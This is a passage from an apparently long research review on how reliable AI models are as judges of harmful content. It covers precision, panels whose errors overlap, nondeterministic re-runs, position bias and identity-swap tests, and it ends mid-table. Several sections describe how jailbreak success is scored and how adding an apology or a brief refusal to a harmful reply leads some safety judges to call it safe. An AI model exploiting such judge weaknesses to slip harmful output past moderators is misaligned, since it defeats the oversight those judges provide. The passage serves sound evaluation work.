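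GPT-5-mini was even more prone to false alarms in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostile online discussion about AI. Its recall was 0.98 but its precision only 0.50, so it flagged about twice as much text as people did. With the same definition and rules, GPT-5.4-mini had the best agreement of the eight language models tested, with a kappa of 0.72. On the hate speech labels that Omar and colleagues used, agreement was 0.53 in panels of three people, about 0.50 when a Gemini model replaced one person, and between 0.41 and 0.48 when an OpenAI model did. The Gemini models came close to an average rater, but the raters themselves often disagreed on this task.

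### Judges that miss more than half

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in the opposite direction. Two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged whether 21,708 responses from nine vision-language models advanced the Chinese government's official narrative, for example by describing tanks near Tiananmen Square in June 1989 as a military parade. Most of the responses described images, but the judges assessed the text. Three human experts labelled 200 responses, and at least two of the three found that 41 advanced the official narrative.

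| Judge | Framing found by people and judge | Only by people | Only by judge | By neither | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 23 | 3 | 156 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 22 | 1 | 158 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

Both judges were usually right when they flagged a response, but they missed more than half of the cases that people identified. Raw agreement with the human labels was still 87% for Opus and 88.5% for GPT-5.5, because most responses did not contain the framing being labeled.

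When a judge makes almost no false alarms, the share it flags is a lower bound on the true share. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.44 and no false alarms flags only 44% of the true cases. Opus flagged 10.9% of all responses, which Yang and colleagues therefore read as "at least" 10.9%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the error rates in the table raises Opus's 10.9% to about 21% and GPT-5.5's 13.2% to about 27%. These estimates are rough because both sensitivities come from only 41 positive cases.

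The lower bound is less reliable for groups of responses in which the framing is rare. Opus wrongly flagged 3 of the 159 responses without the framing, or 1.9%. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever the true share of responses with the framing was below about 3%. For English prompts to models from outside China, Opus flagged only 1.6% of responses, fewer than false alarms alone would have produced at that rate. Its false-alarm rate was therefore probably lower in that group, but 200 labels are too few to show that it was low enough for 1.6% to be a lower bound.

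The bound also depends on treating the experts' majority view as correct. On this question, pairs of experts agreed only 65% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.19. The experts may also have used a broader definition than the judges. The judges' instructions required a specific rhetorical strategy that systematically favoured the official narrative. The experts' instructions also asked for a systematic tendency, but suggested considering whether official state media would need to edit the response. State media might not need to edit a bland description that leaves out everything sensitive, even if it uses none of the listed strategies. Some of the misses may therefore be due to the difference in definitions.

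Yang and colleagues argue that comparisons between groups are safer than the rates themselves. If the judge misses the same share of cases in both groups and the framing is uncommon, those misses largely cancel out of the ratio between them. But their own labels show that Opus didn't miss the same share. It missed 17 of 35 cases from Chinese models and all six from other models, which made the difference between the groups look larger. The Chinese models used the framing 3.2 times as often as the others by Opus's labels, but 1.6 times as often by both GPT-5.5's and the experts' labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat Opus's figure as an upper bound.

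### Close to chance on responses that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result. It studied tests in which researchers try to get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests and a judge model classifies each attempt as successful or not. The team used 100 harmful requests, five attack methods and four open models, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. Four specialized judges, including Llama Guard 3, had accuracies of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 on a balanced set of 2,746 of these. For one judge, AUC on responses from one model ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

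Errors in the human labels can't explain such low scores. The team labelled 2,370 responses itself and paid outside workers to label the rest. When it checked 90 of the workers' labels, it agreed with 95% of them. If the other 5% were errors spread evenly over harmful and harmless responses, a perfect judge would still score about 0.9 on the balanced set.

The team collected human labels only for responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Labelling every response would have been too expensive, because most attempts fail and produce an obvious refusal. People considered 1,437 of the labelled responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five were false alarms by StrongREJECT. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless.

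The four judges therefore had to separate harmful responses from harmless ones that a similar judge had already wrongly flagged, and were not tested on easy cases such as plain refusals. To see how much this can matter, suppose that 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and that a first judge flags 450 of these and 1,600 of the harmless ones. A second judge flags 80% of the harmful responses, 70% of the 1,600 harmless ones the first judge flagged, and 1% of the remaining harmless ones.

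| Second judge | All 10,000 responses | Balanced sample of flagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The same judge performs close to chance on the selected sample and much better than chance on the full set. The near-chance result therefore doesn't apply to unselected text, which Schwinn and colleagues didn't measure. Their sample also leaves out any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so we can't use it to estimate how many harmful responses a judge would overlook.

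The result still counts against these judges. In the example, only 400 of the 1,599 responses that the second judge flags are harmful. Its flags would give a harmful-response rate of 16%, when the true rate is 5%. Its accuracy of 0.87 on all responses would hide this problem, which matters because researchers rely on the flagged responses to measure the success of attacks.

The study also provides little evidence about current general-purpose models, because it tested specialized judges built on models from 2024 or earlier. The better results in the other studies come mostly from general-purpose models, but on different texts. GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 might do much better on the same 2,746 responses. Other researchers can test this with the team's published data.

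### Correcting success rates for precision

False alarms are especially damaging in these tests because researchers usually collect several responses to each request and count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. With 100 harmless responses per request and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the judge would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests, assuming independent errors. An attack can therefore appear to work better because researchers collected more responses.

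Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision for that attack:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

For example, if attack A has a reported success rate of 90% with a precision of 0.25, and attack B has a rate of 60% with a precision of 0.60, the corrected rates are 22.5% for A and 36% for B, which reverses their ranking. In one of the team's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the correction.

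The correction treats every successful request as if it had only one flagged response. Several flagged responses to the same request are better evidence of a real success than one. If the judge's precision is 0.22 and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged response is harmful is 22% with one response, 71% with five and 92% with ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request will often misclassify similar ones.

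Precision also has to be measured on the same attack and chatbot, since both change the mix of responses that the judge classifies. Because the correction ignores harmful responses that the judge missed, it could make a chatbot look safer than it is. Estimating the misses would also require human labels for a random sample of unflagged responses. The team did not collect these labels because most would only confirm that the chatbot had refused.

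### Panels of judges with the same errors

Schwinn and colleagues found that their four judges shared many errors, which limits the benefit of using several judges. They scored the judges' agreement from 0, when the judges split evenly, to 1, when all gave the same verdict. For some of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

Each judge's accuracy fell sharply on responses that all three of the others had misjudged, from 0.59 to 0.30 for one judge and from 0.54 to 0.17 for another. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. At most one of the four judges was right on 971 responses, or 35% of a balanced set of 2,746. Independent errors at these accuracies would have produced about a quarter.

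A shared tendency to flag too much could produce this result even if the judges did not misread the same passages. If four judges each had the error rates in the right-hand column of the table above, with otherwise independent errors, at most one would be right on 34% of the items in a balanced set. Voting would make the over-flagging worse. If three such judges each wrongly flagged 70% of the difficult harmless responses, their majority would wrongly flag 78%.

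Panels did not help much in the other studies either. The majority vote of Reese and colleagues' three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, slightly below the 0.75 of the best single judge. When Biskupski and Kleber had models review their own first verdicts, nearly all combinations of model and prompt got worse. In Yang and colleagues' study, the two judges, from different companies, flagged similar shares of the responses, 10.9% and 13.2%. Without the human labels, these similar shares would have seemed to confirm that the true share was about 12%.

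Bhargava and colleagues also used a second judge from another company, GPT-5.6-sol, whose kappa with Opus 4.8 was 0.985. That agreement is reassuring mainly because the human annotator agreed as well. Disagreement within a panel can still help identify ambiguous texts that people should label, as Schwinn and colleagues suggest. But if people label only those texts, they will miss the errors that all the judges share, so the sample should also include texts on which the panel was unanimous.

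## Repeated judgements of the same content

Besides comparing the verdicts of different judges in a panel, researchers can submit the same item to one judge several times and compare its verdicts, which requires no human labels. The agreement between these verdicts is the judge's test-retest reliability, and it depends on what else changes between runs.

### What can change when the content does not

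Sampling is the most obvious source of variation. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1, a judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7 will answer "unsafe" in about 70% of runs, and two runs will give different verdicts 42% of the time. At temperature 0, the judge always picks the most probable token, so it should give the same verdict every time.

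A model sometimes gives different verdicts on the same content because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, rounding at each step, but to 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains why the order can vary for the same request. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A verdict can therefore depend on how busy the service was. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that research using models as judges often ignores this.

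Such small differences matter mainly for close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several processors and batch sizes and found that the effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Judges that reason before they answer are more vulnerable to these differences, because one different word early on can change the reasoning that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this for reasoning models in general.

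Researchers can deliberately change the other sources of variation. They test the effect of order by swapping two answers or rotating a set of images, and the effect of wording by rewording the instructions or changing the layout without changing the meaning. To test the effect of the model version, they run the same items on successive releases, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does with four versions of MiniMax's model. All of these tests need repeat runs with nothing changed for comparison, because some verdicts would have changed anyway.

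Studies also define the "flip rate" in different ways. If a judge answers "unsafe" in seven of ten runs and "safe" in three, the flip rate is 30% when defined as the share of runs that differ from the majority, but 47% when defined as the share of pairs of runs that disagree (21 of 45).

### Plain re-runs

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four AI models judged chatbot answers against each other, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed model version. On 5,000 comparisons from the benchmark Arena-Hard, two runs of the same comparison disagreed 4.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's verdict varied on about one comparison in eight, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

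A flip rate depends on the items as well as the judge. In a pilot with 80 questions, a different pair of chatbots and a looser answer format, Haiku's rate was about 2.9%, more than 20 times as high.

Much of this variation averages out in totals. Gemini put the same chatbots in its top three and top five in all ten runs, although two less stable judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, changed their top three or top five in about half of the pairs of runs. This suggests that a moderation system could flag a steady share of posts while its verdict on a borderline post changes from run to run. Rankings also changed with the model version. About 5 of the 45 pairs of chatbots switched order between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which matters because deployed services may change version without notice.

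Verdicts vary more at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of runs went against the judge's own majority verdict. At temperature 0, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the service's arithmetic and batching, but also randomized the order of the answers between runs, so position bias could have caused some of the flips.

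*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured accuracy as well as consistency. Three open models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with news articles and other source texts. The accuracy in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity, measured against human labels.

| Judge | Alpha across three runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
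|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower with sampling turned off, which is within the normal variation between single runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but a safer reading is that a run without sampling is about as accurate as any other single run, and that a majority vote is slightly more accurate than either. The judges were less consistent when choosing the better of two chatbot conversations. Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

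Models also tend to agree with themselves more than with other judges. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored short texts for signs of harmful attitudes and gave identical scores across runs 94% of the time. Its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 of these texts had a kappa of only 0.65.

### Ties, position bias and length bias

Norman and colleagues ran the largest study of judges' consistency, collecting about 541,000 judgements at temperature 0 from 21 AI judges from nine companies. On its three benchmarks, judges pick which of two chatbot answers people prefer or which is correct, so the results are only indirect evidence about harm classification. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human labels, raw agreement was 85%, but kappa was only about 0.48.

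Much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa probably comes from ties, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to the correction for chance. Their raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa uses all three labels (first answer, second answer and tie). Suppose people call 19% of the comparisons a tie, the judge never does, and it matches people on 85% of the rest, with wins split evenly between the two positions. Kappa is then 0.70 without the ties and 0.48 with them, so the correction for chance accounts for 15 points of the 37-point gap and the ties account for 22. On RewardBench, where the labels include no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points.

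A kappa of 0.48 may also be close to what people achieve on this task. Haldar and Hockenmaier found 83% raw agreement between people on the MT-Bench items with several human ratings, but an alpha of only 0.48.

Norman and colleagues tested for position bias by showing the judges each pair of answers in both orders. The table compares four of the judges on MT-Bench. A position bias of 0 means the judge favoured neither position overall.

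| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Verdict changes when order is swapped | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.004 |

The first column is one minus the published test-retest reliability. The study reports this reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, but the value fits the study's other consistency results only if it is the raw agreement between pairs of runs.

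Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a position bias but almost never changed their verdicts in identical runs, so nearly all of their changes came from swapping the order. MiniMax M2.7 changed almost as many verdicts as Qwen after a swap, but it had little overall preference for either position, and many of its verdicts would have changed without a swap. Swapping the order changed Opus's verdicts no more often than repeating the same comparison. Finding both Qwen's position bias and MiniMax's poor test-retest reliability required measuring the two separately.

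The order of the answers mattered more on difficult questions. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the median judge changed its verdict in 17% of cases after a swap, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 38% on JudgeBench and 13% on MT-Bench.

Length bias, a tendency to prefer longer answers, was very small. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. However, the study used only one judging prompt, and the correlation doesn't control for answer quality. Rewriting the same answer at different lengths would test length bias more directly.

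### Rewording, reformatting and translating

RAND, an American research organization, includes this test in its open-source software for checking judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software uses a language model to alter items with known labels. Some altered versions differ only in blank lines, spacing or indentation. Others are paraphrased, lengthened, shortened, or rewritten so that the opposite label is correct. The software also submits exact copies, and people can review the altered versions before they go to the judge.

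Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. HarmBench covers harmful chatbot answers, FORTRESS covers misuse related to national security and public safety, and PERSUADE consists of school essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected label or grade.

| Change to the text | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
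|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Layout (three versions) | 50–62% | 73–83% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Correct label reversed | 63% | 50% | not tested |

These scores reflect both instability and ordinary mistakes, because a judge that gives the same wrong label every time also scores badly. On PERSUADE, the judges did worse on exact copies than on paraphrases, so rewording can't explain most of their failures there, and the other rows should be compared with the exact copies. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes hurt performance more than paraphrases do. The HarmBench results support this, but on FORTRESS the paraphrases hurt performance more. Each test had only 10 to 16 items, which is too few to establish either pattern.

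The harness also altered records of AI agents at work, adding violations to 16 and removing them from another 16. GPT-4o and Llama judged 91% of these records correctly, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5 (used here instead of Sonnet) got 81% right. Opus missed 5 of the 16 added violations, and Gemini wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 corrected records. The best panel of three judges did no better than the best single judge.

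In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess a larger set of chatbot answers, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Four of the six judges had an alpha of at least 0.75 across languages when judging whether answers to requests about violence and similar harms were safe. No judge exceeded 0.58 for requests about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as financial advice. On these requests, Command A had a raw agreement of 98.7% but an alpha of 0.09. Very uneven labels cause this gap, and they also make a judge that never flags anything look good.

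The least reliable criterion was whether an answer took account of the user's culture, probably the criterion closest to discrimination. Some of the inconsistency may have come from the translations or from random sampling, since the judges ran at their default temperatures and the study doesn't compare translations with repeated runs on the same text.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) makes this comparison for rewritten policies. Of the verdicts that changed, 18% to 43%, depending on the judge, were on clear-cut cases where the new wording had the same meaning. These shares are upper bounds because moving an exception to the front of a policy may also change its emphasis. In one case, a judge gave the same, apparently wrong, verdict under the original policy and in three re-runs. It called an agent's behaviour unsafe although the agent had correctly refused an illegal request.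 The verdict changed to "safe" when the policy opened with an irrelevant exception.

### Reordering generated images

Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, studied how an unstable judge affects the images users receive. For each of 300 prompts about scenes from ten countries, a vision-language judge picked the best of three or four generated images. It made this choice three times, with the images in a different order each time and without random sampling. People had rated how well each image matched the prompt, from 0 to 1, but the judge was not given these ratings.

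Qwen3-VL-4B, a judge with 4 billion parameters, picked the first image in 49% of cases, compared with 28% expected by chance. Its choice changed with the order of the images for 60% of prompts. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it always picked the first image, so the user would have received an image rated 0, 0.50 or 0.83 depending only on the order. The 8-billion-parameter version picked the first image in 27% of cases, close to chance, but its choice still changed with the order for 43% of prompts.

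Seo then tested a filter that keeps the judge's choice only if it is the same in all three orders. The table shows how much higher the chosen images were rated than images picked at random from the same sets. The 8B figure for stable choices is calculated from the other two.

| | 4B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | +0.039 | +0.097 |
| Same choice in all orders | +0.141 (40% of prompts) | about +0.12 (57% of prompts) |
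| Choice changed with the order | −0.030 | +0.068 |

The filter helped the 4B judge by rejecting choices based only on position. A judge that chooses this way picks a different image each time the order rotates, so its choices never pass the filter. The 8B judge made few such choices. When its choice changed, it may often have been switching between two better-than-average images, so most of the choices the filter rejected were still good.

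If a service showed a random image whenever the filter rejected a choice, the average gain would rise from 0.039 to 0.057 for the 4B judge but fall from 0.097 to 0.068 for the 8B judge. These ratings measure how well an image fits its prompt, so the size of the gains doesn't apply to harm classification. However, a filter on unstable verdicts could fail there for the same reason.

Keeping only the prompts where a second judge agreed with the 4B judge helped only when the second judge had different weaknesses. The 4B judge and a smaller one, SmolVLM2, both favoured early positions, and on the 59 prompts where they agreed, their choice was worse than random (−0.060). CLIP is an older model that scores how well each image matches a text and isn't affected by the order of the images. Where it agreed with the 4B judge, the gain was 0.099. CLIP alone had a gain of 0.069 on all prompts, which was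 better than the 4B judge.

The order may also have affected how stereotyped the chosen images were. The 4B judge's choices had an average stereotype rating of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for random choices, but this difference was not significant after correcting for testing three kinds of error. The difference fell from 0.023 to 0.007 when a majority vote over the three orders decided the judge's choice.

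### What the remedies cost and which errors they remove

| Remedy | Cost | Reduces | Does not remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic processing | Slower service | Changes due to batching | Effects of order and wording, repeatable mistakes |
| Repeating and voting | One call per run | Random variation | Mistakes that the judge makes in most runs |
| Reordering and voting | One call per order | Position bias | Mistakes that do not depend on order |
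| Rewording and voting | One call per wording | Dependence on one wording | Mistakes common to all wordings |
| Abstaining | Repeated calls, plus review of rejected cases | Unstable mistakes | Stable mistakes |

Deterministic processing makes the server do its arithmetic the same way regardless of what else is in the batch. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this slows SGLang by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version of the method from Thinking Machines Lab. It helps auditors reproduce a verdict, but only someone who controls the server can use it. It also doesn't make the judge more accurate. A judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.501 will flag the item every time, even though it gives "safe" nearly the same probability. An operator who can see the score can identify such an item from a single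 run, at least when the judge answers without reasoning first.

Voting helps when the judge is right about an item more than half the time, and hurts when it is right less than half the time. If the judge is correct in 70% of independent runs, a majority vote over three runs is correct 78% of the time, and one over eleven runs is correct 92% of the time. If it is correct in only 30% of runs, a majority vote over eleven is correct just 8% of the time.

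In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took three runs, and reaching 95% took eleven. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. It is therefore cheaper to run every item a few times and then add runs only where the verdicts differ. Repetition does not correct items that the judge gets wrong every time, and for a judge as stable as Haiku was on Arena-Hard, repetition at temperature 0 mostly wastes money.

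Reordering is a better use of extra calls when a judge compares several items. Voting over three orders raised the 4B judge's gain from 0.039 to 0.065, slightly more than the filter with a random fallback. It also increased the median time per decision from 3.5 to 10.6 seconds. Plain repeats and rewordings of the policy are more relevant for a moderator that classifies one image at a time.

Abstaining can require more human work than any other remedy, because someone has to review the rejected cases. The filter would have sent 60% of the 4B judge's prompts and 43% of the 8B judge's to a person. That may be worthwhile for a decision to ban a user, but hardly for a minor choice between pictures. Before using such a filter, an operator needs to check it against human labels for both accepted and rejected cases, and Seo recommends repeating the check whenever the judge changes.

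## Experiments that change one feature or the rules

Repeating a judgement shows how stable a verdict is, but not what it depends on. To find that out, researchers use counterfactual pairs, which are two items that differ in only one chosen feature. If the feature is irrelevant under the policy, such as an apology before harmful instructions, the verdict should stay the same. If the feature decides whether the item breaks the rules, such as a hate symbol on a flag, the verdict should change. Researchers can also keep the item fixed and change the policy.

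A good test includes both changes to irrelevant features and changes that should alter the verdict. A judge that calls everything safe would get a perfect score on the first half of the test, because its verdict never changes, and would fail the second half completely.

Like plain re-runs, tests of irrelevant features need few human labels, but they miss any mistake that the judge makes on both items.

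### One sentence, seven groups

HateCheck is a published set of short English statements for testing hate speech detectors. Wang and Song used 421 of its templates. Each template has seven versions, each naming a different group: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. All seven have the same label, which is "hateful" for 325 templates and "not hateful" for 96. Four language models from Chinese companies classified every version at temperature 0.

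To separate the effect of the group from the difficulty of the sentence, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group:

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. The model Hy4 Preview missed the hateful template "I really can't stand [GROUP] like you" when the group was women, but caught it for the other six groups. The template adds to each group's sum that group's score minus the average score of the other six, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for women and 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 for each other group. If Hy4 had missed all seven versions, the template would have added 0 for every group, because the sentence would have been equally hard for all of them.

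The table shows the excess misses for women on the hateful templates, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity on all 3,728 HateCheck statements.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses, women | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 6.2% |
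| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0.9% |

The most accurate model had the second-largest gap, and the least accurate had the smallest. The gap has little effect on overall accuracy because women are only one of seven groups. Hy4's excess of about 27 missed statements out of 325 adds only about 1.2 points to its overall miss rate on these templates. Random changes between runs could explain some of the mixed verdicts in the last column, but they are unlikely to cause a gap for one group because they should affect all groups alike.

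The models also gave a short rationale for each verdict. Hy4's rationale for the sentence about women included the phrase "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but its rationale for the same sentence about trans people was that it targeted them for their gender identity. Wang and Song searched the rationales for such phrases. Hy4 missed the version about women but caught others in 30 templates. In 22 of these, its rationale treated the statement about women as personal, or as not targeting a group, while its rationale for another group cited protected status. DeepSeek's rationales showed the same pattern in 9 of 16 such templates.

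A rationale may not give the real reason for a verdict, and this one doesn't fit here because the models didn't consistently excuse personal insults. All four called statements such as "You are human garbage" hateful, although HateCheck labels them as not hateful because they don't target a protected group.

Some of the labels are debatable. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, so "women like you" may insult just one person, whereas "trans people like you" mentions a characteristic the speaker had less reason to bring up. A reader could reasonably see more hatred of a group in the second sentence. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Hy4 also passed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

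### A definition that did not close the gap

As a possible remedy, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the judge's prompt. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. The definition may have helped a little, but neither change was statistically significant, and most of Hy4's excess remained.

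The definition had a clearer effect on verdicts about immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its rationales cited their absence from the list. These verdicts count as errors because HateCheck labels the statements hateful, but they follow from a fair literal reading of the definition, which covers national origin and not immigration status. The definition therefore did affect Hy4's verdicts, but not enough to make it treat women like the other groups.

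### Why most over-flagging gaps disappeared

Before Wang and Song controlled for the sentence, GLM seemed biased in a different way. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 harmless templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

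Most of the original gap came from the composition of HateCheck. For some groups only, it includes harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs used this way. A simple comparison of error rates between groups therefore also compared different kinds of sentences.

The control shows where the errors come from, but the errors still do harm. A judge that flags reclaimed slurs silences the people who use them, even if it treats every group's slurs the same way. To fix this, the operator needs a better rule for reclaimed language rather than a correction for statements that mention Black people.

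An identity swap also can't detect errors that affect all groups equally. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it. These errors were spread across the groups, so they hardly affect the excess error, but they would be a serious problem on a site where people argue against racism.

Templates are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary posts. HateCheck's statements are short and explicit, and each template counts equally, however rarely people write anything like it. Real abuse of women may rely on sarcasm, images or earlier messages, and the gap for such posts could be larger or smaller than 8.3 points. The templates do show that changing only the name of the group can change the classification. To learn how much this matters on a particular service, an operator needs to measure error rates for each group on labelled posts from that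 service.

### Apologies and other surface features

Chatbots often apologize when they refuse a harmful request, so apologies are common in safe answers. A judge that just rewarded apologies could therefore agree well with human labels. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether judges favor apologies by adding one to answers without changing anything else. They also tested the effects of adding a fake source or a closing offer of help, rewording answers to make them longer, and changing the order of the answers.

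Their 11 judges were larger and smaller versions of Llama 3, Command R, Mistral, Claude 3 and GPT-4. In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that had an added apology, and the correct verdict was a tie. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two chatbots, and the researchers added an apology to all the answers from one of them. The first column of the table shows the share of wins for the version with the apology minus the share for the version without it. The second shows how many percentage points the apology added to a chatbot's share of wins. The third shows the effect of order, where a positive number means the judge favored the first answer.

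| Judge | Apology, same answer | Apology, two chatbots | Order, two chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The effect was much smaller in the realistic test, probably because two different answers usually give the judge a better reason to choose between them. A 15-point shift could still reverse many chatbot rankings. Command R was the only judge that clearly chose answers with apologies less often. Longer wording and offers of help made little difference in the realistic test, but fake sources lowered a chatbot's share of wins by up to 8 points.

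The judges agreed with people on 62% to 71% of the pairs, but those that agreed more often were not reliably less affected by these features. A panel of three judges chosen partly for their opposite biases did better than the other panels, but apologies and order still affected it.

These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and the study used pairs of answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on single replies, which is closer to moderation. They added fixed text before or after 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, without changing the replies themselves. The table shows how often adding a brief refusal before a harmful reply changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe".

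| Judge | Correct verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt about content only | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% |

Later judges therefore don't all share the weakness. GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable in both studies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had figures no larger than the changes in their plain re-runs. The two studies measured different things, so they can't show whether any one company's judges have improved.

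The two results for GPT-4o-mini differ only because of the grading prompt. The general prompt already told the model to ignore tone and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe, yet a shorter prompt that focused on harmful content worked much better. This helps operators because a prompt is easier to change than a model, but they could hardly have predicted from the two texts which would work better.

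Zhou and colleagues found that taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the rate for GPT-4o-mini with the general prompt only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

### Images edited to remove the violation

Researchers can now use editing models to make image pairs that would be very hard to find. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) started with unsafe images from the LlavaGuard dataset. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for removing whatever broke the policy, and an image-editing model carried it out. GPT-4o then answered about five simple questions on each edited image, such as whether an object that should have stayed was still there.

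The process produced 1,510 pairs, each with an unsafe original and a safe copy. Eight general-purpose vision-language models judged the images one at a time, with the policy in the prompt. The table compares four of these models on the pairs and on ordinary LlavaGuard images, and each cell gives the result for ordinary images first. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

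| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged |
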